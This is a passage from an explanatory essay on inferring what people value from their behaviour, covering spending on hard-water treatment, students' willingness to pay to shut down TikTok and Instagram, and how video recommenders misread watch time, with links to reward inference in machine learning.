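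The case is weaker for taste and odour, which depend on how much the local company invests. In the United States, poorer neighbourhoods face a higher risk of substandard water. Lanz and Provins compared households in areas with many complaints and areas with few, and found similar incomes, ages and health. This is reassuring, but the two groups could still differ in ways the survey did not cover.

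The data come from an online survey in late 2012, with 1,029 households in the hardness analysis and 1,074 in the analysis of taste and odour. The researchers used postcodes to match each household to its water supply zone, an area of about 30,000 people who receive water from the same source. Hardness ranged from 15 to 388 milligrams of calcium carbonate per litre. The researchers had no laboratory measure of taste, so they used complaints about taste and odour per thousand customers.

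Only 12% of households spent money on dealing with hard water, and those that did spent an average of £114 a year. More households (32%) spent money on improving taste and odour, at an average of £89 a year. The table gives the estimated change in average yearly spending when a household rates its water one point worse.

| Quality | Analysis | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardness | Lanz | £7.36 | £13.36 |
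| Hardness | Lanz and Provins | £7.03 | £12.83 |
| Taste and odour | Lanz | £10.99 | £31.23 |
| Taste and odour | Lanz and Provins | £10.80 | £28.83 |

The two analyses use the same survey, so their agreement is not a replication. The later one reweights the households to match the population, and its figures replace the earlier ones.

The hardness result is convincing. Measured hardness predicts the ratings very well. The first-stage F-statistic is 802, and only values around 10 or below usually cause concern. Correcting for endogeneity raises the estimate by about 80%, and dropping all the household characteristics barely changes it.

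The result for taste and odour is much less secure. The F-statistic is only 11, because complaints only weakly predict how a particular household rates its water. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected figure runs from about £8 to £50, which includes the uncorrected £10.80. Complaints are also opinions, and Lanz notes that dissatisfaction might spread by word of mouth.

Lanz and Provins suggest that the uncorrected figures were too low because people learn from using the products. Consistent with this, households that spent more on softening than the model predicted also tended to rate their water as softer than its measured hardness would imply. But the figures would also be too low if people chose ratings on a five-point scale somewhat at random, because the ratings would then be a noisy measure of what they think, and such noise pulls a regression estimate towards zero. The instrument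 corrects for both problems, so the gap between the two columns is good evidence that the simple regression is wrong, but weaker evidence that buying a softener changes people's opinions.

The size of the bias varies between studies. Lanz and Provins cite work by Adamowicz and colleagues on the perceived risk of death from drinking water in Canada, where the uncorrected value was about 70% too low. Bontemps and Nauges studied whether people in three countries drink from the tap and found a bias of only about 10%.

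The last step is to multiply the estimates from the two stages, because a water company needs to know the value of a change in the water rather than in people's ratings of it. An extra milligram per litre raises the hardness rating by about 0.008 points, which increases spending by about 11p a year. Reducing the hardest water in the sample to average hardness would cut a household's spending by about £49 a year, more than a quarter of its bill for water supply.

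A company interested only in that figure could skip the ratings and regress spending directly on measured hardness. Lanz and Provins do this in their survey paper and find that spending falls by £1.00 to £1.30 when hardness falls by 10%. The two-stage estimates imply a fall of about £1.80, presumably because the samples and models differ. Including ratings shows whether people notice the hardness, which the direct regression does not test.

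### When saved spending only bounds the value

The instrument solves the reverse causation problem, but the result is still a change in spending. The earlier derivation concerned the amount a household could save while drinking equally clean water, which is slightly different because households seldom keep everything else the same.

Suppose a £6 cartridge filters 100 litres of dirty tap water or 120 litres of cleaner tap water before it wears out. A household that filters 600 litres a year spends £36. After the tap water improves, the same 600 litres would cost £30. But filtered water is now cheaper, at 5p a litre instead of 6p, so the household might filter 800 litres and spend £40. Spending would then rise by £4, and an observer who used the change in spending to value the improvement would get the sign wrong. Courant and Porter show that this happens whenever demand for the clean product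 is responsive enough to its price.

*Evaluating the benefits of non-marginal reductions in pollution* (Bartik, 1988) deals with improvements too large for the simple formula. The saving in the cost of reaching the household's original quality is a lower bound on the benefit. In the example this is £6, because the household could have gone on filtering 600 litres and kept the difference. The saving at the new quantity is an upper bound. Without the improvement, 800 litres would have cost £48 instead of £40, so an extra £8 would have let the household live exactly as it does now. The improvement is worth between £6 and £8. To calculate these bounds, the analyst has to know what it would cost to reach a given quality with each kind of tap water, and can't work that out from sales figures alone.

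The upper bound fails if tap quality matters in ways that a filter jug can't fix, such as the smell of the water in the shower. The lower bound still holds, because when tap water improves, the household saves on filters and also gets a better shower.

The EPA treats observed savings on protection, treatment and lost time as a lower bound because they omit pain and suffering. Courant and Porter caution that actual spending can fail to give even a lower bound. A household with foul water may install a purifier for £200 a year and end up with better drinking water than its neighbours, who have mediocre tap water and don't purify it. If the household moved next door and stopped purifying, it would save £200 but drink slightly worse water, so the move is worth less than £200 a year to it.

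Households that spend nothing are another problem, and they made up 88% of the hardness sample. They may still value softer water. Their choice shows only that softening wasn't worth its price to them, so the most they would pay for a small improvement is somewhere between zero and the amount the filtering formula gives.

Savings on defensive spending can also be a modest part of the total benefit. Deschênes, Greenstone and Shapiro studied a US market in permits to emit nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone. The market operated only in summer and only in some states. According to emLab, an environmental research group in California, the researchers compared participating states with other states, the years before 2003 with the years after, and summer with winter. People spent about $800 million a year less on medicines, while the fall in deaths was worth about $1.3 billion. The savings were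 therefore a little over a third of the estimated benefit.

### Hazards people don't know about

Households can see limescale in a kettle, but they may not know that their water contains arsenic. *Value of Information and Averting Behavior* (Konishi and Coggins, 2006) gives a simple example of how this affects spending. A household that knows about a contaminant takes the cheapest effective precaution, while one that doesn't know spends nothing and suffers the harm. If the precaution costs $50 a year and the harm is equivalent to losing $200, the contaminant costs the informed household $50 and the uninformed one $200. Estimating these costs from spending would give $50 for the informed household and nothing for the uninformed one.

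Leggett (2002), in *Environmental Valuation with Imperfect Information*, makes the general point that people choose based on perceived quality, but their welfare depends on actual quality. Konishi and Coggins (2008) extend this argument in *Environmental risk and welfare valuation under imperfect information*. They show that a small reduction in risk is worth more to people who underestimate the risk than to people who judge it correctly, provided that protection does more good where the risk is higher. People who underestimate a risk protect themselves too little, so they are exposed to more of it.

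Households that spend more on precautions can therefore value cleaner water less, and there is some evidence that this happens. *A General Framework for Estimating Willingness-To-Pay To Avoid Endogenous Environmental Risks* (Konishi and Adachi, 2009) analysed a survey that told people about the risk from arsenic in drinking water, reminded them what their own precautions achieved, and asked what they would pay for cleaner water. Cutting arsenic from 50 to 10 micrograms per litre was worth about $56.50 a year to households that took no precautions and $39.90 to those that did.

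This order appeared only after Konishi and Adachi corrected for unobserved traits, such as general caution, that might make people both protect themselves and offer more money. Before that correction, households that took precautions seemed to value cleaner water more. The order matters more than the dollar figures, which come from answers to a hypothetical question and depend on a statistical model of those traits.

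Mistaken beliefs can also inflate spending. EPA notes that people tend to overestimate very small or unfamiliar risks. In a study of cycle helmets by Jenkins, Owens and Wiggins, recounted in the OECD chapter, a child's helmet cost about $6.50 a year and reduced the yearly risk of death by about 1 in 447,000. Parents who bought one therefore appeared to value preventing a child's death at $2.9 million or more. If those parents thought the helmet cut the risk by ten times as much, the same purchase would imply only $290,000.

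Lanz's remedy does not solve this problem, because it requires people to observe the water's true quality and base their opinions on it. Where they don't, the first stage shows little connection between measured and perceived quality, so the analyst can at least see that spending is a poor guide to the value of clean water.

### What a behavioural log would need

IRL could use the household model almost unchanged. Tap water quality is part of the state, filtering is an action that costs money and changes the quality of the drinking water, and the reward depends only on the drinking water and the money left over, not on the filter itself. A machine that learned this reward would recommend filters where the tap water is bad and would count cleaner tap water as a success, even though filter sales would then fall.

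The model can also be used to infer the value of the circumstance itself, which choices within a single circumstance cannot reveal. Filtering and a better tap provide the same drinking water, so the price of filtering reveals the value of a better tap. This works only as far as the remedy can replace the better circumstance. The comforting show improved a bad evening by only 1 of the 4 points separating it from a good one, so what the viewer would give up to watch it reveals little about the value of the other 3.

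An analyst using this method has to know what the remedy costs and how well it works. Bresnahan and Dickie (1995), in *Averting Behavior and Policy Evaluation*, conclude that transferring a value from one setting to another requires an estimate of the protective technology. A streaming service's log contains neither the cost nor the effect, because subscribers pay nothing extra for another episode and the service doesn't measure how they feel afterwards. The log also omits the reason for the choice, which Lanz and Provins had to ask about, and the people who needed help but never looked for it.

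Outside variation in mood is even harder to find. Hard water works as an instrument because geology varies from place to place for reasons unrelated to what people want. Rainy weather doesn't work as an instrument for low mood because it also keeps people indoors, where they watch more television whatever their mood. Instruments that researchers have proposed for reward models must likewise affect choices only through the variable they are meant to shift. A platform can randomly change what it recommends and, with a measure of mood, could learn whether a show helps. But this changes which shows people are offered and not the mood they start in, just as changing the supply of filters doesn't change the water.

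## Social media: using a platform because others use it

On social media, a person's circumstances consist largely of what other people are doing, so her own choice changes theirs. A household that buys a water filter, by contrast, doesn't make its neighbours' tap water worse. A student may join Instagram because her friends make their plans there, which gives the next student more reason to join. Joining can be the right choice for her even if she wishes that none of them had joined.

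In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) describe a product market trap, in which people choose to use a product because others use it but would be better off if nobody did. The researchers looked for such traps among American college students by offering them money to leave TikTok or Instagram, first alone and then together.

### Three prices for four weeks away

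The study's participants were students recruited in the summer of 2023 through College Pulse, an online survey company. The main analysis covers 371 TikTok users, 235 Instagram users and 361 students who did not use the platform they were asked about. For comparison, another 272 students answered the same questions about map apps, such as Google Maps.

Each student revealed the smallest payment she would accept to deactivate her account for four weeks. She had no reason to overstate or understate it, because a computer would draw the payment at random. If the draw exceeded her price, she would deactivate her account and receive the amount drawn. Otherwise she would keep her account and get nothing. Suppose access is worth $55 to her. If she claims $80 and the computer draws $70, she misses a $15 gain. If she claims $30 and it draws $40, she gives up something worth $55 for $40. In practice,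 students accepted or rejected a series of offers, which narrowed each student's price to a $20 range. The researchers told them that one student from each university would actually take part, with screenshots of app use as proof.

The first price was the payment users wanted for leaving the platform while everyone else stayed. TikTok users wanted $55 on average and Instagram users $47, and about nine in ten wanted some payment. Economists normally use this price to measure what a product is worth to its users.

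Bursztyn and colleagues then described a larger deactivation, which they would run at any university where they recruited more than two-thirds of the students. In one version, they would offer every participating student money to leave, and each user named a price knowing that the others had received offers too. The average prices fell to $39 and $37, as expected if a platform is less useful when fewer fellow students use it.

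In the other version, one randomly chosen student would decide whether all participating students, including herself, had to deactivate. The researchers promised to pay the others just enough to make up for their loss, so she did not have to worry about them. She first chose with no money involved, and the researchers then added money to the option she had turned down. A student who still chose deactivation when the alternative came with $20 was in effect paying $20 to have everyone deactivate.

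With no money involved, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users chose the shutdown. The table gives the average value users placed on keeping the app in each case.

| Who leaves | TikTok | Instagram | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| The user, after others receive offers to leave | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| All participating students | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |

Students who did not use TikTok would give up $65 to shut it down, and including them moves the TikTok average from −$24 to −$43. *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief by the same team (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), repeats these figures. The Instagram result is weaker. Answers varied so widely that the 95% confidence interval for Instagram users runs from about −$20 to +$7, and the median user wanted about $10 to accept the shutdown.

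### Why both students join

These prices also show how much harm comes from being left out. In *u(a, s)*, the circumstance *s* is now what everyone else does. If a campus where nobody uses TikTok has a value of zero, the averages give

*u*(use, others use) − *u*(stay off, others use) = 55

*u*(use, others stay off) = 39

*u*(use, others use) = −24.

Combining the first and last lines gives *u*(stay off, others use) = −24 − 55 = −79. For the average user, staying off TikTok while everyone else uses it is $79 worse than being on a campus where nobody uses it. Joining recovers $55 of that loss, much as a filter reduces the harm from bad tap water.

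Now suppose the campus has only two students, Ana and Ben, who both have these average values.

| | Ben uses TikTok | Ben stays off |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana uses TikTok** | Ana −24, Ben −24 | Ana 39, Ben −79 |
| **Ana stays off** | Ana −79, Ben 39 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |

If Ben uses TikTok, Ana is better off using it too, at −24 instead of −79. If he stays off, she is still better off using it, at 39 instead of 0. Ben faces the same choice, so they both use it and end up at −24, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if they both stayed off. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither of them is addicted or mistaken about anything.

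An agreement to stay off would be fragile, because whoever broke it would gain $39. If using TikTok alone were worth less than nothing, each would willingly stay off as long as the other did, and a credible promise would be enough to keep both off. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students may like being among the few on campus who can follow new trends. People elsewhere would still be posting, so the $39 doesn't measure the value of an empty platform.

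Real students differ more than Ana and Ben do. According to the policy brief, the first people to join a platform usually like it for its own sake. As it grows, staying off becomes harder, so even people who wish the platform didn't exist join. A company can therefore gain users by making things worse for people who stay off. The brief's examples are TikTok hiding comments and X hiding full threads from people without accounts. The Australian university UNSW (2026) describes a separate economic model with a similar result, in which a platform can grow by intensifying the competition for followers and likes, even though this harms its users. Training a feed to maximise engagement could create the same incentive without anyone intending it.

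### What students said about staying

The researchers also asked whether students would prefer to live in a world without the platform. Among users, 33% said yes for TikTok and 57% for Instagram, compared with 5% for maps. The order was the reverse in the campus-wide choice, where TikTok was less popular than Instagram. One possible reason is that a TikTok user may welcome a month off without wanting to lose the app for good. Instagram users estimated that only 60% of their mutual friends there were college students, so many of their friends would still be posting during a campus shutdown.

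Users who preferred a world without the platform then explained in their own words why they still used it. The researchers sorted the answers into categories, and an answer could belong to more than one.

| Reason mentioned | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of missing out | 40% | 76% |
| Addiction | 33% | 11% |
| Entertainment | 31% | 21% |
| Information | 16% | 15% |
| Convenience or work | 6% | 8% |

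The category "fear of missing out" was broad and included anyone who said they used a platform because other people did. "Everyone else uses it so I feel that I will be missing out," one Instagram user wrote. But when the researchers asked the same groups how they would feel if only they deactivated, fewer than four in ten mentioned missing out, and about a third said they wouldn't mind. Fear of missing out is a common reason for staying, but it may not account for the whole $79.

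Addiction could also make people want a shutdown, since someone who can't stop scrolling might want the app taken away. That probably explains some of the TikTok answers. But the offer to leave the app while others stayed would also have helped such a person stop, and only 8% of TikTok users would take it without payment.

### Why randomising one person's access is not enough

In the example of the comforting show, a coin toss revealed the show's true effect. A coin toss that decides whether Ana has TikTok correctly measures what access is worth to her while Ben uses it, which is $55, the difference between the two cells in the left-hand column of the payoff table. To learn whether the two of them are better off with TikTok, a researcher has to compare the top left cell, where both use it, with the bottom right one, where neither does. A larger trial of the same kind would only measure the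 $55 more precisely.

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, makes this distinction in the debate over teenagers' mental health. If *Y* is a person's depression score, then

local effect = *Y*(only she quits) − *Y*(nobody quits)

global effect = *Y*(everybody quits) − *Y*(nobody quits).

Most published trials estimate something close to the local effect. Felton compares these trials to asking one person to give up smoking in a cramped, badly ventilated building full of smokers. A teenager who quits social media may still see posts on her friends' phones, pick up their anxiety, or find that they rarely meet in person. Small effects in these trials are therefore weak evidence that mass adoption did little harm, though they don't show that it did a lot.

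An instrumental variable has the same limitation if it changes one person's use but not anyone else's. Recording how many others use the platform doesn't solve the problem either. A log covering campuses with many users and campuses with few could show how the advantage of joining over staying off depends on that number. But if other people's use harms users and non-users equally, that harm cancels out of the choice, just as the value of a bad evening did.

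Researchers cannot observe what these campuses would be like today without the platform, so they have to ask people to imagine it or try to create those conditions. Felton favours trials that randomise whole schools, but acknowledges that students have friends elsewhere and that many would not comply.

In January 2025, days before a planned American ban on TikTok, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues surveyed 900 TikTok users aged 18 to 27 for *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (2025). On average, the users put the chance of a ban at 46%. The researchers asked how much users would need to be paid to give up another app for four weeks, either if they alone had left TikTok or if everyone had lost it. When they imagined leaving by themselves, about as many users valued Snapchat less as valued it more. But the share who valued Snapchat more under a ban than after leaving by themselves was 15.5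 percentage points larger than the share who valued it less. An experiment on individuals would not have shown that Snapchat can replace TikTok when everyone moves together. The researchers did not ask whether users would welcome the ban, and TikTok was down for only about 14 hours.

The same paper describes an attempt to create the collective alternative, in which more than 800 University of Chicago students limited their Instagram and TikTok use to an hour a day for two weeks. For every 10 minutes they cut, they spent 8.6 minutes more on other social apps. The study had no randomised control group, so other changes during those weeks could have contributed. If the figure is roughly right, students who leave one platform together may move to another, and social media use would continue in a world without TikTok. Bursztyn runs NOMO, a company that organises collective breaks from social media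 and supplied data for the paper, and both he and Gentzkow hold shares in it.

### Options that were never on offer

An observer who concludes that Ana is glad TikTok exists because she uses it has misunderstood her options. She could only choose between using TikTok and being left out, since a campus without it was not available to her.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study this kind of mistake in inverse reinforcement learning. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper, larger packet concludes that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

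The error enters through the choice formula, which for more than two options is

P(*c* given *r*, *C*) = e^*βr(c)* / the sum of e^*βr(c′)* over every option *c′* in *C*.

Here *r* is the reward function, *C* is the set of available options, and *β* is how reliably the person picks the better ones. If the robot adds an option to *C* that the person never had, it treats her as having rejected that option.

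Freedman and colleagues simulated people and robots on small grids with patches of lava, where the robot could be wrong about which options the person had. They classified these mistakes by how the robot's set of options overlapped with the person's and whether the person could choose the best one, then measured the reward the robot lost by learning from the wrong set. The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake, so a wrong set often made no difference to what the robot did. The worst results came when the best option was only in the robot's set and the person also had options that the robot's set left out. The average loss was 2.06 in that case, compared with 0.23 when the robot's set included everything the person could do. In one case, a simulated person had two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot wrongly assumed she had several better routes and no worse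 ones, so it inferred that she wanted to walk through lava.

The usual way of valuing a platform can lead to the same mistake. Economists often set the value of not using a product at zero, however many other people use it. In Ana's case, this replaces her real alternative, being left out at −79, with a campus without TikTok at 0. She values using TikTok at less than 0, but the observer infers from her choice that she prefers it to a campus without TikTok.

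Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a larger set of options when in doubt. That would not be enough here, because an observer who lists all three outcomes still assumes that Ana turned down a campus without TikTok. With the correct pair of options, the observer learns only that she prefers using TikTok to being left out. The researchers used simple grids and generated most of the sets at random, so the size of the losses is weak evidence about real platforms, but assuming the wrong pair of options is enough to make the observer infer the reverse of Ana's preference.

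### How far the result can be trusted

The students were volunteers, and only 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Of those who agreed, 57% preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who refused. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%, which is still a large share. According to the policy brief, older adults may worry less about missing out and use social media more for information. Children may differ too, and the experiment included nobody under 18.

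Four weeks is also a short time, and students knew that they could return to their accounts afterward. After a year, they might miss a platform more, or they might have found other ways to keep in touch and miss it less. Bursztyn and colleagues leave open whether students would stay off a platform together for longer.

A more serious doubt is whether students believed the campus-wide shutdown could happen. It never took place, and College Pulse's panel included about 7% of undergraduates at the universities in the sample, far short of the two-thirds target. The researchers concede that their instructions came close to deception. Students in the Instagram experiment nevertheless put the chance of reaching the target at 45% on average. According to the appendix to Bursztyn and colleagues' paper, those who thought it more likely valued Instagram at −$19 in the campus-wide choice, compared with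 +$4 for the rest. This suggests that disbelief did not create the negative values, although people who dislike Instagram may also expect others to join a shutdown.

Using a map app hardly harms people who don't use one, yet the average value of map apps also fell, from $49 when a student would leave alone to $17 when everyone would leave. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students may dislike big technology companies or seeing other people on their phones. If such attitudes or the way the question worked caused the whole $32 fall, and lowered the values of the other apps by the same amount, the corrected campus-wide values would be about +$8 for TikTok and +$26 for Instagram.

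That correction is probably too large, since being surrounded by people on their phones is a real harm of other people's use. The fall was also $21 larger for Instagram than for maps, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. There is therefore good evidence that other people's use makes staying off worse and that many users are in a trap. It is less certain that the average user would be better off without either platform.

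Many students value these platforms for their own sake. Even in the campus-wide choice, 40% of TikTok users and 54% of Instagram users preferred to keep things as they were. Knowing how often people open an app would do little to distinguish these users from those who are trapped. Daily TikTok users wanted $23 more than less frequent users did to leave on their own. If everyone left, the gap was $14 and too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and daily Instagram users valued the platform about $2 less than occasional users did.

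## Video feeds: what a recommender learns from time spent

When a student opens TikTok, the app records how many seconds she spends on each video. The company uses these records to choose her next videos, then records how long she watches those. A wrong inference about why she watched one video can therefore affect which videos she sees later.

### From a swipe to a ranking

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes this process on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. Each day, a typical user receives about 400 videos, watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds, and spends 1.8 hours on the app.

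When she opens the app or swipes, her phone requests more videos. The recommender narrows billions of videos down to several million candidates and predicts how she would respond to each one, including how long she would watch and whether she would like or share it. The predictions draw on features of the video, on context such as her location and the time of day, and on her embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises the tastes the system has inferred from her past engagement. The company gives each kind of response a weight that suits its business goals. In simplified form,

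score = *w*₁ × predicted watch time + *w*₂ × P(like) + *w*₃ × P(share) + …

The recommender ranks the candidates by score and sends her the top 10 to 20. She watches some and swipes past others, and the platform later updates its models on the new logs.

Her circumstances affect whether she swipes. If she is tired, bored or anxious, she may let a video run that she would skip on another day. Videos on this platform replay until she swipes, so dozing off could produce a very long view unless the company filters it out. The log includes the hour, but not why she is awake. Engineers do correct for some influences on watch time. A long video collects more seconds than a short one whatever people think of it, and *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) reviews several methods of removing that effect. Those methods need each video's length, which the platform knows.

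An invented example shows what can happen when the missing influence is sleeplessness. A user sleeps well on nine nights out of ten, and watches 20 videos before bed on each of them. On the tenth night she can't sleep and gets through 180. That one night supplies half of her 360 records. Her feed contains equal numbers of cooking videos and celebrity gossip, and she gives them these average times:

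| | Ordinary evening | Sleepless night | Average over all records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 24 seconds | 8 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Gossip | 6 seconds | 30 seconds | 18 seconds |

A recommender that ignores the time of day ranks gossip first every evening, although on nine evenings out of ten she watches cooking for four times as long as gossip. As gossip takes over the feed, she sees fewer cooking videos, so the system collects less evidence that would correct its mistake. Showing more of the same kind of video can also keep people watching. In an experiment on a purpose-built video site, *WatchLens* (2026) compared suggestions from the current video's category with suggestions from all five of the site's categories. People stayed longer when the suggestions came from the same category.

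A recommender that takes the hour into account might learn to show her cooking videos at 10 p.m. and gossip videos at 3 a.m. But as with the comforting show, a company that judges its feed by total viewing would still do better when she has a bad night.

### Does timing matter more than content?

Wu and Liang (2025), in *When or What?*, conclude that timing influences engagement more than topic does, where timing means the calendar year, not the hour or the viewer's state. They collected transcripts and view counts for 4,475 TED talks published between 2006 and 2022. A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, sorted the talks into 14 topics such as emotions, politics and the brain. In a regression of views on topic and year, the coefficients for years were generally larger than those for topics. When Wu and Liang did the same for the number of talks on each topic,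 the topics had the larger coefficients, which suggests that speakers' choices depend less on the year than audiences' choices do.

This is weak evidence that the occasion outweighs the content. The size of each coefficient depends on which year and topic serve as the baseline, so comparing them doesn't show how much each factor explains. Topic and year together gave a pseudo-R² of 0.249, a rough measure of fit where 1 is perfect. The view counts are totals, so a talk's year also reflects how long it has been online and how large TED's audience was. The regression counted years without talks about minorities as zero views, which made the topic look unpopular, although its average views were among the three highest. Fourteen broad topics also leave out most of what makes one talk better than another. Views of a topic varied a good deal from year to year, and Wu and Liang link some of the changes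 to events such as the pandemic. But the data can't show whether people watched a talk out of curiosity or because they were stuck at home.

### When users watch more than they want to

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. In their model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to each item as it comes, like someone reaching for another potato chip. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and its preferences are the ones that count as the user's own. Four quantities determine how a session goes:

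- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that she is still interested.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that she moves on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.
- *W* is what she would gain by spending the time of one item on something else.

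On average she is interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items, and each one leaves her better off by *v* − *W*. After that she would like to stop, but she stays as long as the items keep hooking her, which is another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. These are worth nothing to her, and each costs her *W*. Therefore

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

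She knows roughly what a visit will be like, so she stays away if its net value would be negative. The table shows how her behaviour changes with *p* when *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9.

| Moreishness *p* | Items watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (29 if she came) | 0 (−9 if she came) |

At *p* = 0.9 she watches nearly twice as much as at *p* = 0 and gains a tenth as much. Better content could also have lengthened the session. If *p* were zero and *q* were about 0.95, she would still watch 19 items, but she would be interested throughout and gain 19. The platform can't distinguish these cases by session length alone.

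If a company made this feed steadily more moreish, her sessions would lengthen until *p* passed about 0.91, when she would abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only *p*, the setting that maximises viewing gives the user zero net value. This happens even without greed, because the platform takes longer sessions as a sign that users are happier.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement still comes close to maximising users' welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. When the most engaging feed is not the best one for users, it must either be more moreish than the best one or hold their interest for longer with less valuable items, such as a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

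### The same feed on a sleepless night

The model concerns inner conflict, in which a user does something she doesn't want to do on reflection. Circumstances are a different source of error. Someone who can't sleep may watch videos for an hour and fully approve of that choice on reflection, because the alternative is to stare at the ceiling.

The model can represent this through *W*. If *p* is zero, there is no inner conflict, and she opens the app whenever *v* is greater than *W*. If videos are worth 0.5 each, she doesn't open the app on an ordinary evening, when *W* is 1, but she does on a sleepless night if *W* falls to 0.2. Her visit that night shows only that the videos are better than lying awake.

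A low *W* can also bring her back to a feed she normally avoids. In the last row of the table, she stays away because a visit would have a net value of −9. If *W* falls to 0.2, the net value rises to 14.2, and she watches 29 items on average. Here too, a high net value means that she gets a lot of relief, not that she is having a good night.

So when people's circumstances lengthen a session, their behaviour during it doesn't reveal why it is long, just as in the model. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms track how many people visit as well as how long they stay, because a moreish feed drives away people who have better things to do. This remedy works less well when circumstances change. If a hard winter leaves people with less to do, more of them will visit even though the feed is no better.

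### A reminder to go to sleep

Kleinberg and colleagues expect suggested breaks to shorten sessions on a feed that makes people want to keep watching, because a dull interruption gives the user's reflective self a chance to leave. In 2022, the platform that Luo and colleagues studied tried something similar, and use of the platform went up.

Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips of under 30 seconds telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From April 29 to May 6, the platform raised the scores of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of its users. The boost made a clip more likely to appear but didn't guarantee it, and the boost stopped once a user had received one. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the other 90%, all of whom had used the app on the first day.

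During the campaign, treated users spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. After the campaign, the overall effect continued at about 0.8% to 1% for six weeks and then faded, while the late-night effect was still 3.6% in the eighth week.

Only 18.5% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group, so those who received one because of the campaign must have reacted strongly. Luo and colleagues put the rise in their late-night use at 93%. That percentage is probably too high, because they divide the increase by an average that includes the third or so of the sample who didn't use the app at night that week. People who are on the app at 3 a.m. presumably start from a much higher level, so the same increase is a smaller percentage for them.

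Because the platform chose the treated users at random, the campaign almost certainly raised use. The reason is less certain, but Luo and colleagues propose an explanation they call forced exploration. On this account, the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities before the campaign, so it rarely showed them celebrity videos and collected too little evidence to correct the estimate. The reminders produced new evidence, and the recommender changed the rest of the feed accordingly. In support, they found that treated users' feeds shifted towards games, anime, sports and other categories that were already common in the feeds of celebrity fans. The shift outlasted the campaign. Time spent on live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't select, did not change.

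Luo and colleagues also consider explanations that involve only the users. If the clips had been a novelty, the effect should have faded quickly. If they had advertised celebrity content, people should have become more likely to watch videos of that kind when the feed offered them, but people became more likely to watch almost everything. The researchers think this is because the recommender also got better at choosing videos within each category. They acknowledge that the clips might instead have made people feel warmer towards the platform, though in that case live streams should probably have benefited too.

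Some of the evidence for forced exploration is weak. During the campaign, the share of celebrity videos in treated users' feeds rose by only 0.03 percentage points, or about one extra video in 3,000. Luo and colleagues expected the largest shift among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit that pattern, but none of the differences between groups is statistically significant.

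Late nights may also have caused the change in the feed, the reverse of the forced-exploration explanation. Perhaps the friendly clips kept some people up, and a week of late nights made it harder for them to return to an earlier bedtime. If people watch more games and anime at 3 a.m. than at lunchtime, their daily mix of videos would shift even if the recommender had learned nothing new about their tastes. Luo and colleagues analyse the mix of videos over whole days, so their analysis can't separate the two explanations. Comparing the feeds of treated and control users at the same hour would be a better test.

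The experiment did not measure sleep or well-being. Luo and colleagues describe the outcome as a better match between users and videos, but acknowledge that the effect on users' welfare is an open question. More viewing at 3 a.m. could mean that people found videos they had been missing, or that they were more tired the next day.

### Asking people what they want

Platforms have good reasons to rely on behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that every visit produces data, while surveys produce orders of magnitude less. *Mend the Measurement Gap* adds that some people are more likely than others to respond to surveys, so the answers come from a selected group. Even deliberate signals can be ambiguous. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) note in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that people on Twitter may favourite a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation.

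Some platforms now combine the two kinds of data. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company added survey answers to its ranking of short videos. Randomly chosen viewers rate how well a video matches their interests on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). A marketing-trade article, *Meta's New Reels Algorithm Prioritises "True Interest" Over Engagement* (Lakhani, 2026), reports that precision rose from 48.3% with the older signals to 63.2% with the surveys. Precision here is the share of videos predicted to interest viewers that actually do. Meta also reports gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction.

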